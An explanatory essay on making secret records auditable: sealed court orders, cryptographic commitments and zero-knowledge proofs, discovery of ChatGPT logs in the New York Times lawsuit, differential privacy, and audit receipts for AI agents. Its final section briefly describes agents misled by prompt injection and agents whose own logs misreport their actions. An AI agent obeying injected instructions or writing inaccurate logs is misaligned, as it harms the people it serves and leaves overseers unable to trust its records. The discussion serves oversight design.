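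In July 2013, Jason Leopold, an investigative reporter, applied to have sealed court orders in Washington, D.C., opened. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press later joined him. Prosecutors gave them totals, some details from a tenth of one type of case, and four redacted samples. The trial court refused to order much more because unsealing would take too much work. It also rejected their First Amendment claim because there was no tradition of openness for such papers.

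The appeals court reversed the refusal seven years after Leopold applied. *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* (Garland, 2020) relied on the older common law right to inspect court records and held that the workload can affect how and when a court releases a record, "but not … whether it may be released at all". The same rule should apply to a benefits department that says redaction is too much work. The department may need more time, but the workload doesn't justify permanent secrecy.

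The case then went back to the trial court, where prosecutors proposed 180-day seals that they could ask to extend, and wanted the court's clerks to remind them when a seal was about to expire. Chief Judge Howell (2020), in a later ruling also titled *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold*, told the prosecutors to track the dates themselves. If they missed one, they would probably have to explain to her why the papers should stay secret. She also required them to remove personal details before release, because the people named in the papers didn't know about them and so could not object.

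That ruling covered one district. Police and prosecutors across the country still obtain hundreds of thousands of secret orders and subpoenas a year in criminal cases, and no official statistics cover the methods they use most, according to *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Wyden and three other senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026. It would require courts to publish surveillance orders and the applications for them once the surveillance ended, unless the government obtained a seal, according to a more detailed summary from his office (2026).

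Even a legal deadline may not be enough to get a secret ruling released. In March 2026 the foreign intelligence court ruled on how agencies search Americans' messages. Government documents say the government reviews such rulings for release within 180 days. That period ended on 13 September, but the ruling was still secret in late October, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). Wyden and another senator demanded an explanation. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The senators could complain only because they knew that the ruling existed and when it was due.

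### Fixing a file without showing it

A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files with the same code, or recover an unknown file from its code except by guessing the file and checking whether its code matches. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

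A *cryptographic commitment* uses such a code to fix the content of a document without revealing it. It has to be *hiding*, meaning that the published code gives away nothing about the document, and *binding*, meaning that whoever published it cannot later produce a different document that fits. One simple method joins a random value *r* to the end of the document *m* and publishes the hash of both:

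*c* = SHA-256(*m* followed by *r*)

To open the commitment, the publisher releases *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*.

Suppose the benefits department refuses a woman's claim because its software thinks she has undeclared savings. The department could commit to the decision as follows:

1. On the day of the refusal, its computer saves three files: the exact version of the model, the bank records the model received, and the outcome with its grounds.
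2. The computer draws a new 256-bit random value for each file and calculates the three commitments.
3. The department publishes the commitments under a case number and keeps the files and random values to itself.
4. A year later, it gives the files and random values to an observer, who recalculates the commitments and compares them with the published ones.

If all three match, the observer has the files that existed when the department published the commitments. If the department has since swapped in a corrected model or added a missing bank statement, at least one won't match.

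Without the random values, anyone could discover some of the contents by guessing. The outcome file might be a standard form that says either "paid" or "refused", so a neighbour who could fill in the rest could hash both versions and see which matched. A bank balance between zero and £100,000 has about ten million possible values to the penny, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in seconds. The random value has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, too many for anyone to try. The department must also use a new one each time. If it used the same value for everyone, identical outcome files would have identical commitments, and opening one case would let people guess the contents of all the others.

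A commitment matches only the complete file, so if the department blacks out the woman's name, the hash changes and the check fails. It would be better to commit separately to each item, such as her name, her balance and the grounds for refusal. The department could then open some items to the public, others only to an auditor, and her name to nobody. Short items are easy to guess, so each would need its own random value.

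The department also has to publish the commitments somewhere it can't edit them. *Accountable Algorithms*, an article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), suggests a newspaper or the US government's official journal. The department could also use an append-only ledger, a shared record where people can add entries but nobody can change or delete them.

The department might still refuse to open a commitment, or claim that it has lost the file. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the contents would count against the department, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. For benefits, a simple rule would be to treat the refusal of a claim as wrong if the department cannot open the commitment for it, unless the department can justify the refusal afresh.

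The delay should apply only to outsiders. The woman needs her records immediately if she wants to appeal, and the commitments would let her check that the tribunal receives the same records.

### How AUDIT works

Smith's cover sheets inspired a more ambitious design by researchers at MIT. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes AUDIT, a system meant to let the public check surveillance while it is still secret. AUDIT combines commitments with two other tools.

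A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A bank could use one to prove that a customer's savings are below the limit for a benefit without disclosing the balance. Roughly speaking, software turns the statement into a large set of equations, and the proof shows that the bank knows numbers that solve them. If the statement is false, the equations have no solution, so the bank could not in practice produce a proof that passes the check.

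In AUDIT, each of the people involved adds something to a public ledger:

1. A judge approves a surveillance request and posts a commitment to the order, along with the date when the seal expires. The judge can add other facts from Smith's cover sheet.
2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order.
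3. The company checks the order, hands over the data, and posts a commitment to what it sent. It adds a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that nobody has changed the order.

The researchers built and tested proofs for simpler statements than these. One shows that the police know what is inside their own commitment and so could open it later. Another shows that two commitments have the same content, for example that the email address in the police request is the one the judge approved. This second proof also reveals which order the request came from, so a third shows only that the address matches one of up to 1,000 orders.

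The other tool, *multi-party computation*, lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three judges want to know how many orders they issued in total. Each judge splits their number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of three servers.

| | Orders issued | Part sent to server 1 | Part sent to server 2 | Part sent to server 3 |
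|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 52 | −61 | 16 |
| Judge B | 12 | −30 | 25 | 17 |
| Judge C | 4 | 11 | 40 | −47 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 4 | −14 |

Each server adds up the parts it received and announces the total. The three totals, 33, 4 and −14, add up to the right answer, 23, but no server has seen any judge's number. A real system chooses the parts so that even two of the three are useless for guessing the number. In AUDIT, the twelve regional appeals courts would run the servers. Judges' figures would stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve was honest and nobody had broken into its server.

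Frankle and colleagues ran their tests on a single computer with 16 processor cores, using made-up figures for the statistics.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes, shorter than this table |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
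| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges exceeded a limit | Tens of minutes in the largest tests |

Those times are short compared with the hours or days the process already takes police and courts. The largest burden is storage, because whoever makes the proofs needs keys of several hundred megabytes. Anyone who kept the random numbers used to generate those keys could forge proofs, so the researchers propose that several institutions generate the keys together. This is safe if at least one of them destroys its share of the random numbers.

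The ledger could also reveal too much. In a district with few surveillance orders, a criminal gang might notice that the local judge had just approved one and change its behaviour. The researchers suggest that judges could sign entries as "a court in this region" or post them through the regional appeals court. A benefits department would have the same problem if it posted each decision separately, because a landlord who knows when a tenant applied could look for an entry from that week. The department could instead post each day's decisions together.

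### What happens if nobody posts

AUDIT works only if people record what they did. If the police send the company a different request from the one they posted, the company can report it to the judge. If neither reports the mismatch, the ledger won't reveal it. The researchers admit this and propose that judges check the ledger whenever prosecutors use the data in court. But that doesn't help people who are never charged, and Smith thought there were many of them.

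Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubt in *SAMPL* (2019) that companies would report the police, because the companies might fear retaliation. They also object that AUDIT's proofs show only that the police and the company know about an order, not that they are obeying it. This second objection is too harsh, since a proof that the request contains the approved email address shows some obedience. But it is true of the simplest proof, and AUDIT's researchers did not test a proof about the data the company handed over.

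In SAMPL, an independent enforcer, such as a government inspector, sits between the police and the company. Every request and reply passes through the enforcer, who can check that each one stays within the order without reading the customer's emails. This is an improvement, but it depends on people using the official channel. Panwar and colleagues cite an official report that phone company employees gave the FBI records after only a conversation or an email, and no enforcer would have seen those requests.

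### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

AUDIT is for checking that people stayed within a court order, and Kroll and colleagues apply the same tools to decisions made by software. An agency commits to its decision rule before any applications arrive, and then to the inputs and outcome in each case. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Anyone can check that every case refers to the same rule, even if the rule is secret.

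They call this *procedural regularity*, meaning that the agency applied one set of rules, fixed in advance, to everyone. It would rule out several kinds of abuse. For instance, a corrupt tax office could not choose its victims first and then write an audit rule to select them.

Their main example is the lottery in which the US State Department awards about 50,000 immigration visas a year. Some applicants suspect that it favours friends of the American government, and that suspicion can put winners in danger at home. Programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code would not have settled such doubts, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and gave a different result every time it ran. Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications secret.

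Kroll and colleagues would have the program calculate all its random choices from a single starting number, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed and the inputs could repeat the draw. To stop officials from picking a seed that gives the result they want, the department would create it by combining a secret number it had committed to in advance with numbers drawn at a public ceremony. It would then publish a proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners.

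A proof of this kind would have done little to help the Spanish widow whom BOSCO refused an electricity discount. If BOSCO's code left out widows, the ministry could have proved that it applied the same faulty code to all of them. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one, and they want an oversight body to check that the code follows the law. They also argue that publishing code is often unnecessary, but BOSCO is a good counterexample because Spain had no such body.

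An agency can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the rule's results are unbiased. Amsterdam's Smart Check used neither gender nor nationality, so it would have passed this test for both, but its results were still biased.

### The cost for large models

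These proofs are harder to make for large AI models because a proof must cover every calculation the model performs. A language model with billions of parameters (the numbers it learned in training) does billions of multiplications to produce a single word.

These proofs take much less computing than they used to. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, without revealing the parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model roughly a hundred times smaller.

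At zkLLM's speed, an agency that made 100,000 decisions a year, with one run for each, would need about three graphics processors running continuously. A government could afford that, but the leading commercial models are much larger. An agency that rents one also can't make the proofs itself because it doesn't have the parameters, so its contract would have to require the company to provide them.

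For most decisions, the agency could use a method that takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. It could make a cryptographic commitment to the model, inputs and output on the day of the decision, which takes almost no computation, and let an auditor rerun a random sample of cases later. This works only if the auditor may see the model and the inputs, and if the run is repeatable. The agency would have to save the seed and the software settings as well as the model. Even then, different hardware can round numbers slightly differently, which may occasionally change a word in the output. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when nobody outside the agency may ever see the model or the data.

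A proof about a language model's output shows only that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, so the text could still be false. If the model made up a bank account, the proof would still confirm that the model wrote the sentence about it.

### False inputs and missing decisions

Commitments fix the information that the software received, whether or not it was true. If the tax office sent the benefits department another person's savings by mistake, every hash would match and every proof would be valid. The woman's bank could digitally sign her records, which would prevent the department from inventing a balance. But the bank can also make mistakes, so an auditor would still have to compare some records with claimants' own papers.

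The department might also leave decisions out. AUDIT has some protection against this because an independent judge posts the first entry, but in an automated refusal the department fills every role. Claimants could help check the entries. If the refusal letter gave the case number and the random value for the outcome, the woman could look up her own entry. If it was missing or did not match, she would have evidence to show a reporter. People who were secretly marked for investigation get no letter, so an auditor would have to compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as the number of cases that reached the investigators.

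Extra entries are a problem too. Kroll and colleagues point out that visa officials could enter invented applicants in the lottery and give any winning places to people they choose. A benefits department could similarly add thousands of easy, correct decisions to make its error rate look better. An auditor who draws a random sample should therefore contact the claimants as well as read their files.

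Finally, somebody has to keep the random values, because nobody can open the commitments without them. The department could lose them, or delete them if a case became embarrassing, so an independent body should hold a copy. That body would need good security, because anyone who stole the values could discover the shorter items, such as a claimant's bank balance, by guessing.

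## Twenty million ChatGPT conversations as evidence

A court can order a company to give its logs to an opponent in a lawsuit, however carefully the company guards them. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for copying millions of its articles to train AI models. Other news publishers brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York now handles together. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, and the evidence was in the users' conversations.

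Those users were not involved in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT was not making decisions about them. But their conversations are event logs, and the judges had to decide how much of a log outsiders need and who may read it, questions that a log of benefit decisions would also raise.

### Chats that users had deleted

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep every conversation. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes about evidence in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users deleted. Four months later the company still hadn't said whether it would. *Order* (Wang, 2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

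OpenAI called this sweeping and invasive. Wang replied that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it fair to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably do, but people also delete chats about their health or marriage, and the order covered those too.

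Wang lifted the duty on 9 October 2025. The chats OpenAI had already saved stayed available for the case, and the company still had to preserve data from accounts the *Times* had flagged, according to *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025).

### How many conversations are enough?

OpenAI has tens of billions of consumer logs in compressed storage, according to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI said it could not search the logs without decompressing them, so the two sides negotiated a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, and in August they accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers chose the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the content.

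For a common error, a sample of a thousand is plenty. But ChatGPT so rarely repeats an article word for word that a thousand chats would almost certainly contain no example. OpenAI based its sampling proposals on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *n* is the number of conversations, *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. OpenAI's expert eventually reported 1.2 copied passages per million conversations. By this formula, measuring that rate to within 0.48 per million requires about 20 million conversations. That margin is 40 percent of the rate, so the estimate is still rough. With 120 million conversations, the margin would have been about 16 percent of the rate.

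### Do unrelated conversations matter?

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI wanted to search it by keyword and hand over only the chats that concerned their articles. It pointed out that the publishers had originally requested logs "related to" their content. The publishers themselves estimated that such logs made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited a case about a weight-loss app in which a judge had ordered a keyword search instead of the disclosure of all chats from 2,500 users.

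According to the news report *OpenAI slams court order*, the publishers answered that their experts needed complete output to study how ChatGPT fetches and presents news, how people use it and how often it makes things up. They also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking.

Wang gave them the whole sample in another *Order*, dated 7 November 2025. She said OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details, together with the court's existing protective order, would not protect users. She also relied on a case in which music publishers had obtained five million records from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, and that each of those records was a single prompt and answer. The second distinction is fair, because someone who chats for an hour reveals much more than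 someone who asks one question.

Wang's stronger reason concerned fair use, the rule that OpenAI says allows it to train on articles without permission. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found that even chats without copied text could bear on that defence. Fair use depends partly on what the copying is for and whether it harms the market for the original. It would help OpenAI if people mostly use ChatGPT to fix code, and help the publishers if they use it in place of a newspaper, even when ChatGPT uses its own words. A keyword search could easily miss a summary that never names the newspaper it came from.

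Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an appeal ruling that stopped a regulator from getting thousands of wiretapped conversations without a check for relevance. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people wiretapped, because users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept the conversations in the normal course of business, according to a footnote in the News Plaintiffs' motion. He added that OpenAI had found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome option.

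Stein ruled that Wang's orders were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That is the test for such an appeal, so he did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same. English open justice allows a judge to restrict publicity only as far as necessary, but Stein did not apply a similar limit to the intrusion on privacy.

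Stein's point about voluntary disclosure would not apply to welfare. Nobody has to tell a chatbot about their debts, but a person who needs a benefit has to show the department her bank statements, so his reasoning implies that her claim to privacy should be stronger than a chatbot user's.

### Experts inside, public outside

A protective order limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. In this case, the order lets the publishers' lawyers and hired experts study the conversations for the lawsuit, while the public sees none of them. *Times* reporters should have no more access than the public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes further controls meant to prevent the newspaper from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

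OpenAI didn't think this was enough. In a letter to Wang, it wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order (OpenAI, 2025). The comparison has some force on privacy, but Google doesn't write people's emails, whereas ChatGPT writes half of every conversation, and what it writes is the subject of the lawsuit. Wang also widened the group of readers by ordering OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it over their books (OpenAI, 2025).

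The arrangement let experts hired by opposing sides search the same chats. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the sample, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The experts for the *Times* and the Daily News group arrived at 0.00011 percent, according to the trade site PPC Land, which took both figures from OpenAI's September 2026 brief. The near agreement between the two sides is better evidence than either figure alone.

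Whether 24 copied passages is a small number depends on how many conversations there are. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000, or between 7,000 and 17,000 allowing for the margin of error. The count leaves out close paraphrases.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Redactions cover much of what each side considers its best evidence, and nobody outside the case can read the 24 passages in context. OpenAI's public brief does reprint one real user's chat, about when Hurricane Helene would reach land, but it is harmless and the company's lawyers chose it. An expert who noticed ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice in these logs would presumably need permission to warn anyone, much like the experts who found flaws in Dräger's breath-testing software.

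The company that holds the data may also control the conditions for inspecting it. OpenAI set up a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could inspect its training data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers later erased their search results. OpenAI says it was making a change that the *Times* had requested, and that no data was lost. A benefits department that let researchers inspect its data on these terms could slow them down without refusing them anything, so someone outside the department should run the inspections.

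### What the redaction software missed and what it ruined

OpenAI removed names and other identifying details from the 20 million conversations, but argued that this could not guarantee anonymity. It gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the searches of 650,000 people without their names. Two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches.

Conversations reveal more than searches because people explain themselves. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to help him appeal against a benefit refusal, and mentions that he drove the school bus in his village until his epilepsy was diagnosed in March. Software can easily mask his name and phone number. But he describes his job, village and illness in ordinary words, and together these details identify him to anyone who lives there, as they would in a redacted judgment.

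Software that masks every possible clue causes the opposite problem. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation by Wang's calculation. At a hearing in January she called the data "unusable". A week later OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers said it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which their experts needed to search for.

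The same word can help identify a person in one chat and be evidence in another, so no setting of the software would have satisfied everyone. A benefits department has an easier task with its decision records because it knows which field contains the claimant's name. But it would face OpenAI's problem with caseworkers' notes or claimants' messages to an assistant.

### The conversations that were missing

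The News Plaintiffs now say the sample is skewed. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats they had picked because it had since deleted them, despite the preservation order, and replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total replaced at 10 percent of the sample, though their own figures add up to closer to 9 percent.

At the rate the experts found, the lost chats would have contained about two copied passages, too few to matter unless those chats were unusual. The publishers argue that they were, because the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news pages on the web. The public version of their motion blacks out the figures that would show the size of the shortfall. If OpenAI had published commitments to the conversations when the publishers picked them, anyone could at least have seen which ones it failed to produce.

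The publishers also accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs, when it already had a set of 78 million de-identified conversations and tools to search them. OpenAI said those chats came from the same pool as the sample and so added nothing new. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, including those 78 million, from before it installed a filter against copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The parties were to discuss safeguards for users at a confidential conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026), so the people in the chats could not find out how the lawyers proposed to protect them.

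In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million conversations and to treat widespread copying as proven. OpenAI called this an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The request was still pending in early September. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not ruled on the copyright claims at the start of November.

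### Publishing patterns instead of conversations

An AI company can also tell outsiders how people use its product without showing them any conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system for this called Clio, which works roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
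2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts neighbouring summaries into groups.
3. Claude reads some summaries from each group, compares them with summaries from outside it, and writes a title and description for the group.
4. Clio drops every group that contains too few conversations or too few different users.
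5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal something private.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, for analysts to browse.

Clio might report a group called "appeal a welfare decision" if 3,000 people ask for help with a refused benefit, but complaints from four people in one village about the same official are either merged into a larger group or fall below the minimum group size. This works like k-anonymity, with conversation topics in place of ages and postcodes.

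Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, though real conversations are messier. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single chat had looked suspicious, so reading them one at a time would probably not have exposed the network.

Anthropic still publishes figures of this kind. Its January 2026 Economic Index report drew on a million conversations with Claude and a million records from businesses that build on its models. Anthropic also released the aggregate data for others to analyse. People worked with Claude on a task in slightly more than half the conversations, and handed the task over in most of the rest. OpenAI used a similar approach for a study in September 2025, in which software sorted about a million ChatGPT messages into categories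 without any researcher reading them.

Outsiders can learn things from these reports that they could not learn otherwise, but each company chooses the sample, the categories and the questions. The publishers could not have learned from either company's categories how often its chatbot copied an article. An outside body could propose questions for the company to run on its data, as Allard and colleagues suggested for court rulings.

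Clio's privacy also depends on a language model following instructions and on thresholds that seem sensible. Nobody can say exactly how much a determined reader could learn from its output, particularly by comparing two releases. In 2025, researchers at Google addressed this with Urania, a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

### Adding noise to a count

That guarantee is *differential privacy*. It requires that the published results would be almost as likely to come out the same way if any one person's record were different. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two sets of records that differ in one person's record, and *M* is the method that turns records into a publication. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible publications,

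Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon). A small ε gives strong privacy because exp(ε) is then close to 1, which makes the two probabilities nearly equal.

For a count, the publisher can meet this condition by adding a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution. The number is as likely to be negative as positive, its average size is 1/ε, and 95 percent of the time its size is at most about 3/ε. This much noise is enough because changing one person's record changes a count by at most one.

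Suppose a benefits department publishes the number of claims it refused in two towns. Each person has made one claim, and everyone knows how many claims there were.

| | Large town | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 20,000 | 40 |
| Claims refused | 4,000 | 12 |
| Published count at ε = 1, 95 percent of the time | 3,997 to 4,003 | 9 to 15 |
| Published count at ε = 0.1, 95 percent of the time | 3,970 to 4,030 | −18 to 42 |

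The noise hardly matters in the large town. Even at ε = 0.1, the stronger privacy setting, a reporter can see that the department refused about 20 percent of claims, and would notice if a software update produced 300 more refusals. In the small town, where the true rate is 30 percent, the reporter would see a rate between 22 and 38 percent at ε = 1, and at ε = 0.1 the published number is too noisy to be useful.

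Now suppose a neighbour in the small town knows the outcome of every claim except one woman's, and 11 of those claims were refused. From an exact count of 12, he could work out that the department refused hers too. With noise, a published 12 could also have come from a true count of 11. If he initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that her claim was refused, the published count could raise his estimate to at most 73 percent at ε = 1, or 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1.

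The noise protects her less each time the department publishes something new about the same claims. If it released the count every day with fresh noise, the neighbour could average the results and get close to the true figure. The ε values add up, so ten tables at 0.1 each give the same overall guarantee as one at 1. The department therefore has to set a total in advance and decide which questions to use it for. Observers should have a say in both, because a department could use up the total on tables that make it look good.

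### Whether one refusal was right

Suppose the software refused this woman's claim because it mistook her late mother's savings for her own. A reporter who suspects this cannot confirm it from the town's refusal count, because under differential privacy the published number would look nearly the same if the department had paid the claim. A statistic that revealed the mistake would have to depend heavily on one person's record, and differential privacy prevents that.

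Clio's groups have the same limit. They might show that thousands of people asked a chatbot about refused benefits, but not whether it gave any of them the right advice. Even an exact count of wrong refusals would not help the reporter with this case.

To test the decision, the reporter needs the bank records, the rule and the grounds for the refusal. The woman can give her these if she is willing to talk and knows that a reporter is interested. For everyone else, the department could let outside experts read a random sample of files under conditions like those in the *Times* case, with no copying of personal details. It should also let them publish the mistakes they find, which a protective order often does not permit.

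## Records of what AI agents do, and who may see them

A benefit refusal is a single decision, so a reporter who has the bank records, the rule and the grounds has most of the relevant information. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, calling other software or moving money, and a mistake can happen at any step.

Suppose the department accepts that it wrongly refused the woman's claim and tells an agent to pay her the £640 it owes. The agent opens her file, checks her income on the tax office's system, recalculates the award, looks up her bank details, tells the department's bank to pay her and emails her to say the money is coming. The money never arrives because the agent used an account that now belongs to her former partner.

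An outsider would have to follow all six steps to find out what went wrong, and probably no single organisation has a full record of them. One company supplies the model, another runs the agent, and the tax office and the bank each see only the request they received. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *Auditable Agents* that details of how an agent produced its output often disappear when people copy that output into an email or another system.

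The agent's own event log is usually the fullest record of what it did, but the agent or the company that runs it writes that log. If the agent confused two accounts and paid the wrong one, its log may show a payment to the right one.

### A receipt for one payment

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that nobody should rely on such a log. An agent may misbehave because of a bug, or because someone hid instructions in a document it read (prompt injection), and the same faulty program then writes the record. The company that runs the agent can also edit the log afterwards. Figuera would have the service that receives the agent's request write the record instead, as a shop writes a receipt. In his design, Sello, the £640 payment would work as follows:

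1. The department gives the agent a digital permit. The permit contains the department's public encryption key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the department can open. Whoever issues the permit signs it, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
2. The agent sends the bank the permit and the payment instruction.
3. The bank checks the signature on the permit, then makes the payment or refuses it.
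4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes (short codes that change if the text does) of the instruction and its own reply.
5. The bank locks the receipt with the department's key, signs it with its own key and posts it to a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
6. The department later finds the receipt by searching the log for a hash of the permit. It checks the bank's signature and unlocks the receipt.

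The department can now hash the instruction in the agent's log and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the agent logged the right account but sent the bank the wrong one, the hashes differ. The department would still have to ask the bank which account the agent named, unless the bank had included it in the receipt. If the agent sent the wrong account and logged it accurately, the hashes match, and the department has to look for the mistake at an earlier step.

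Receipts add little computing work. On Figuera's laptop, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond and checking one took less. Each receipt was under 500 bytes. The tests used a simulated log, so the times exclude posting a receipt over the internet.

The log is public, but outsiders can't read the receipts. They can see which service signed each one and a code for the permit, so they could count how often an agent dealt with a particular bank. Sello therefore protects the department from a dishonest contractor but does little for a reporter who suspects the department. Figuera suggests an extension, not yet built, that would let a regulator, as well as the owner, open each receipt without the owner's help. For benefit payments, the second reader could be an independent body that also answers to the public.

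### Receipts that nobody posts

Figuera acknowledges that if an agent acts without calling any service that issues receipts, the log stays empty, just as it would if the agent had done nothing. He suggests that chosen services send regular signals, so that a missing signal would look suspicious, but the company that runs the agent could block those too.

Whoever runs the public log could also withhold receipts. If the department asks for its twenty receipts and gets only ten, those ten still pass every check, so the checks don't reveal that the others are missing. The department could avoid this by downloading the whole log or by having services post to several logs. Sello also can't detect a bank that colludes with the agent's operator to issue false receipts. If the department loses its private key, nobody can ever read its old receipts, which might benefit a department that wants to avoid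 scrutiny.

The largest gap is that no service issues these receipts, because none has a reason to. Figuera thinks this could change if a law required receipts, payment companies refused to settle without them, or customers paid more for services that provided them. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for six months, but lets the system write its own log. A government could start by requiring receipts for its own payments, since it chooses its banks and contractors.

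### What an auditor would need

A receipt shows that the bank received an instruction, but not whether an official approved the payment or where the old account number came from. Nian and colleagues list five requirements for an audit that can reach a defensible conclusion.

| Requirement | What the auditor must establish | In the £640 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The amount and account, not just the fact of a payment |
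| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action | Failed attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | Whether an official approved the payment, if the rules require it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Which program supplied the old account details, and who set it to work |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone changed the record | Signatures, or hashes that link each entry to the one before |

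An auditor who checks an agent's record against a rule can find that the agent followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that the record has too little information to tell. For example, if an official must approve payments above £500 but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't check that rule, however much else the log contains. The log's designers should therefore start from the rules and work out which facts each one depends on.

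The researchers also tested whether such records are practical. Their program, Aegis, intercepts an agent's requests before they take effect, applies the rules and signs a record of each decision. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless requests. But the company that runs the agent would probably run Aegis too. The signature would show that nobody had altered the record since it was signed, but it wouldn't show that the record was true. Figuera's receipts address that weakness, but they miss every payment that Aegis blocks, because those payments never reach the bank, so a department would need both Aegis and the receipts.

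They also tried to identify which agent wrote which text when the logs were missing, using statistical patterns that each agent leaves in its writing. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, the success rate was only 22 to 24 percent, so the method cannot replace logs.

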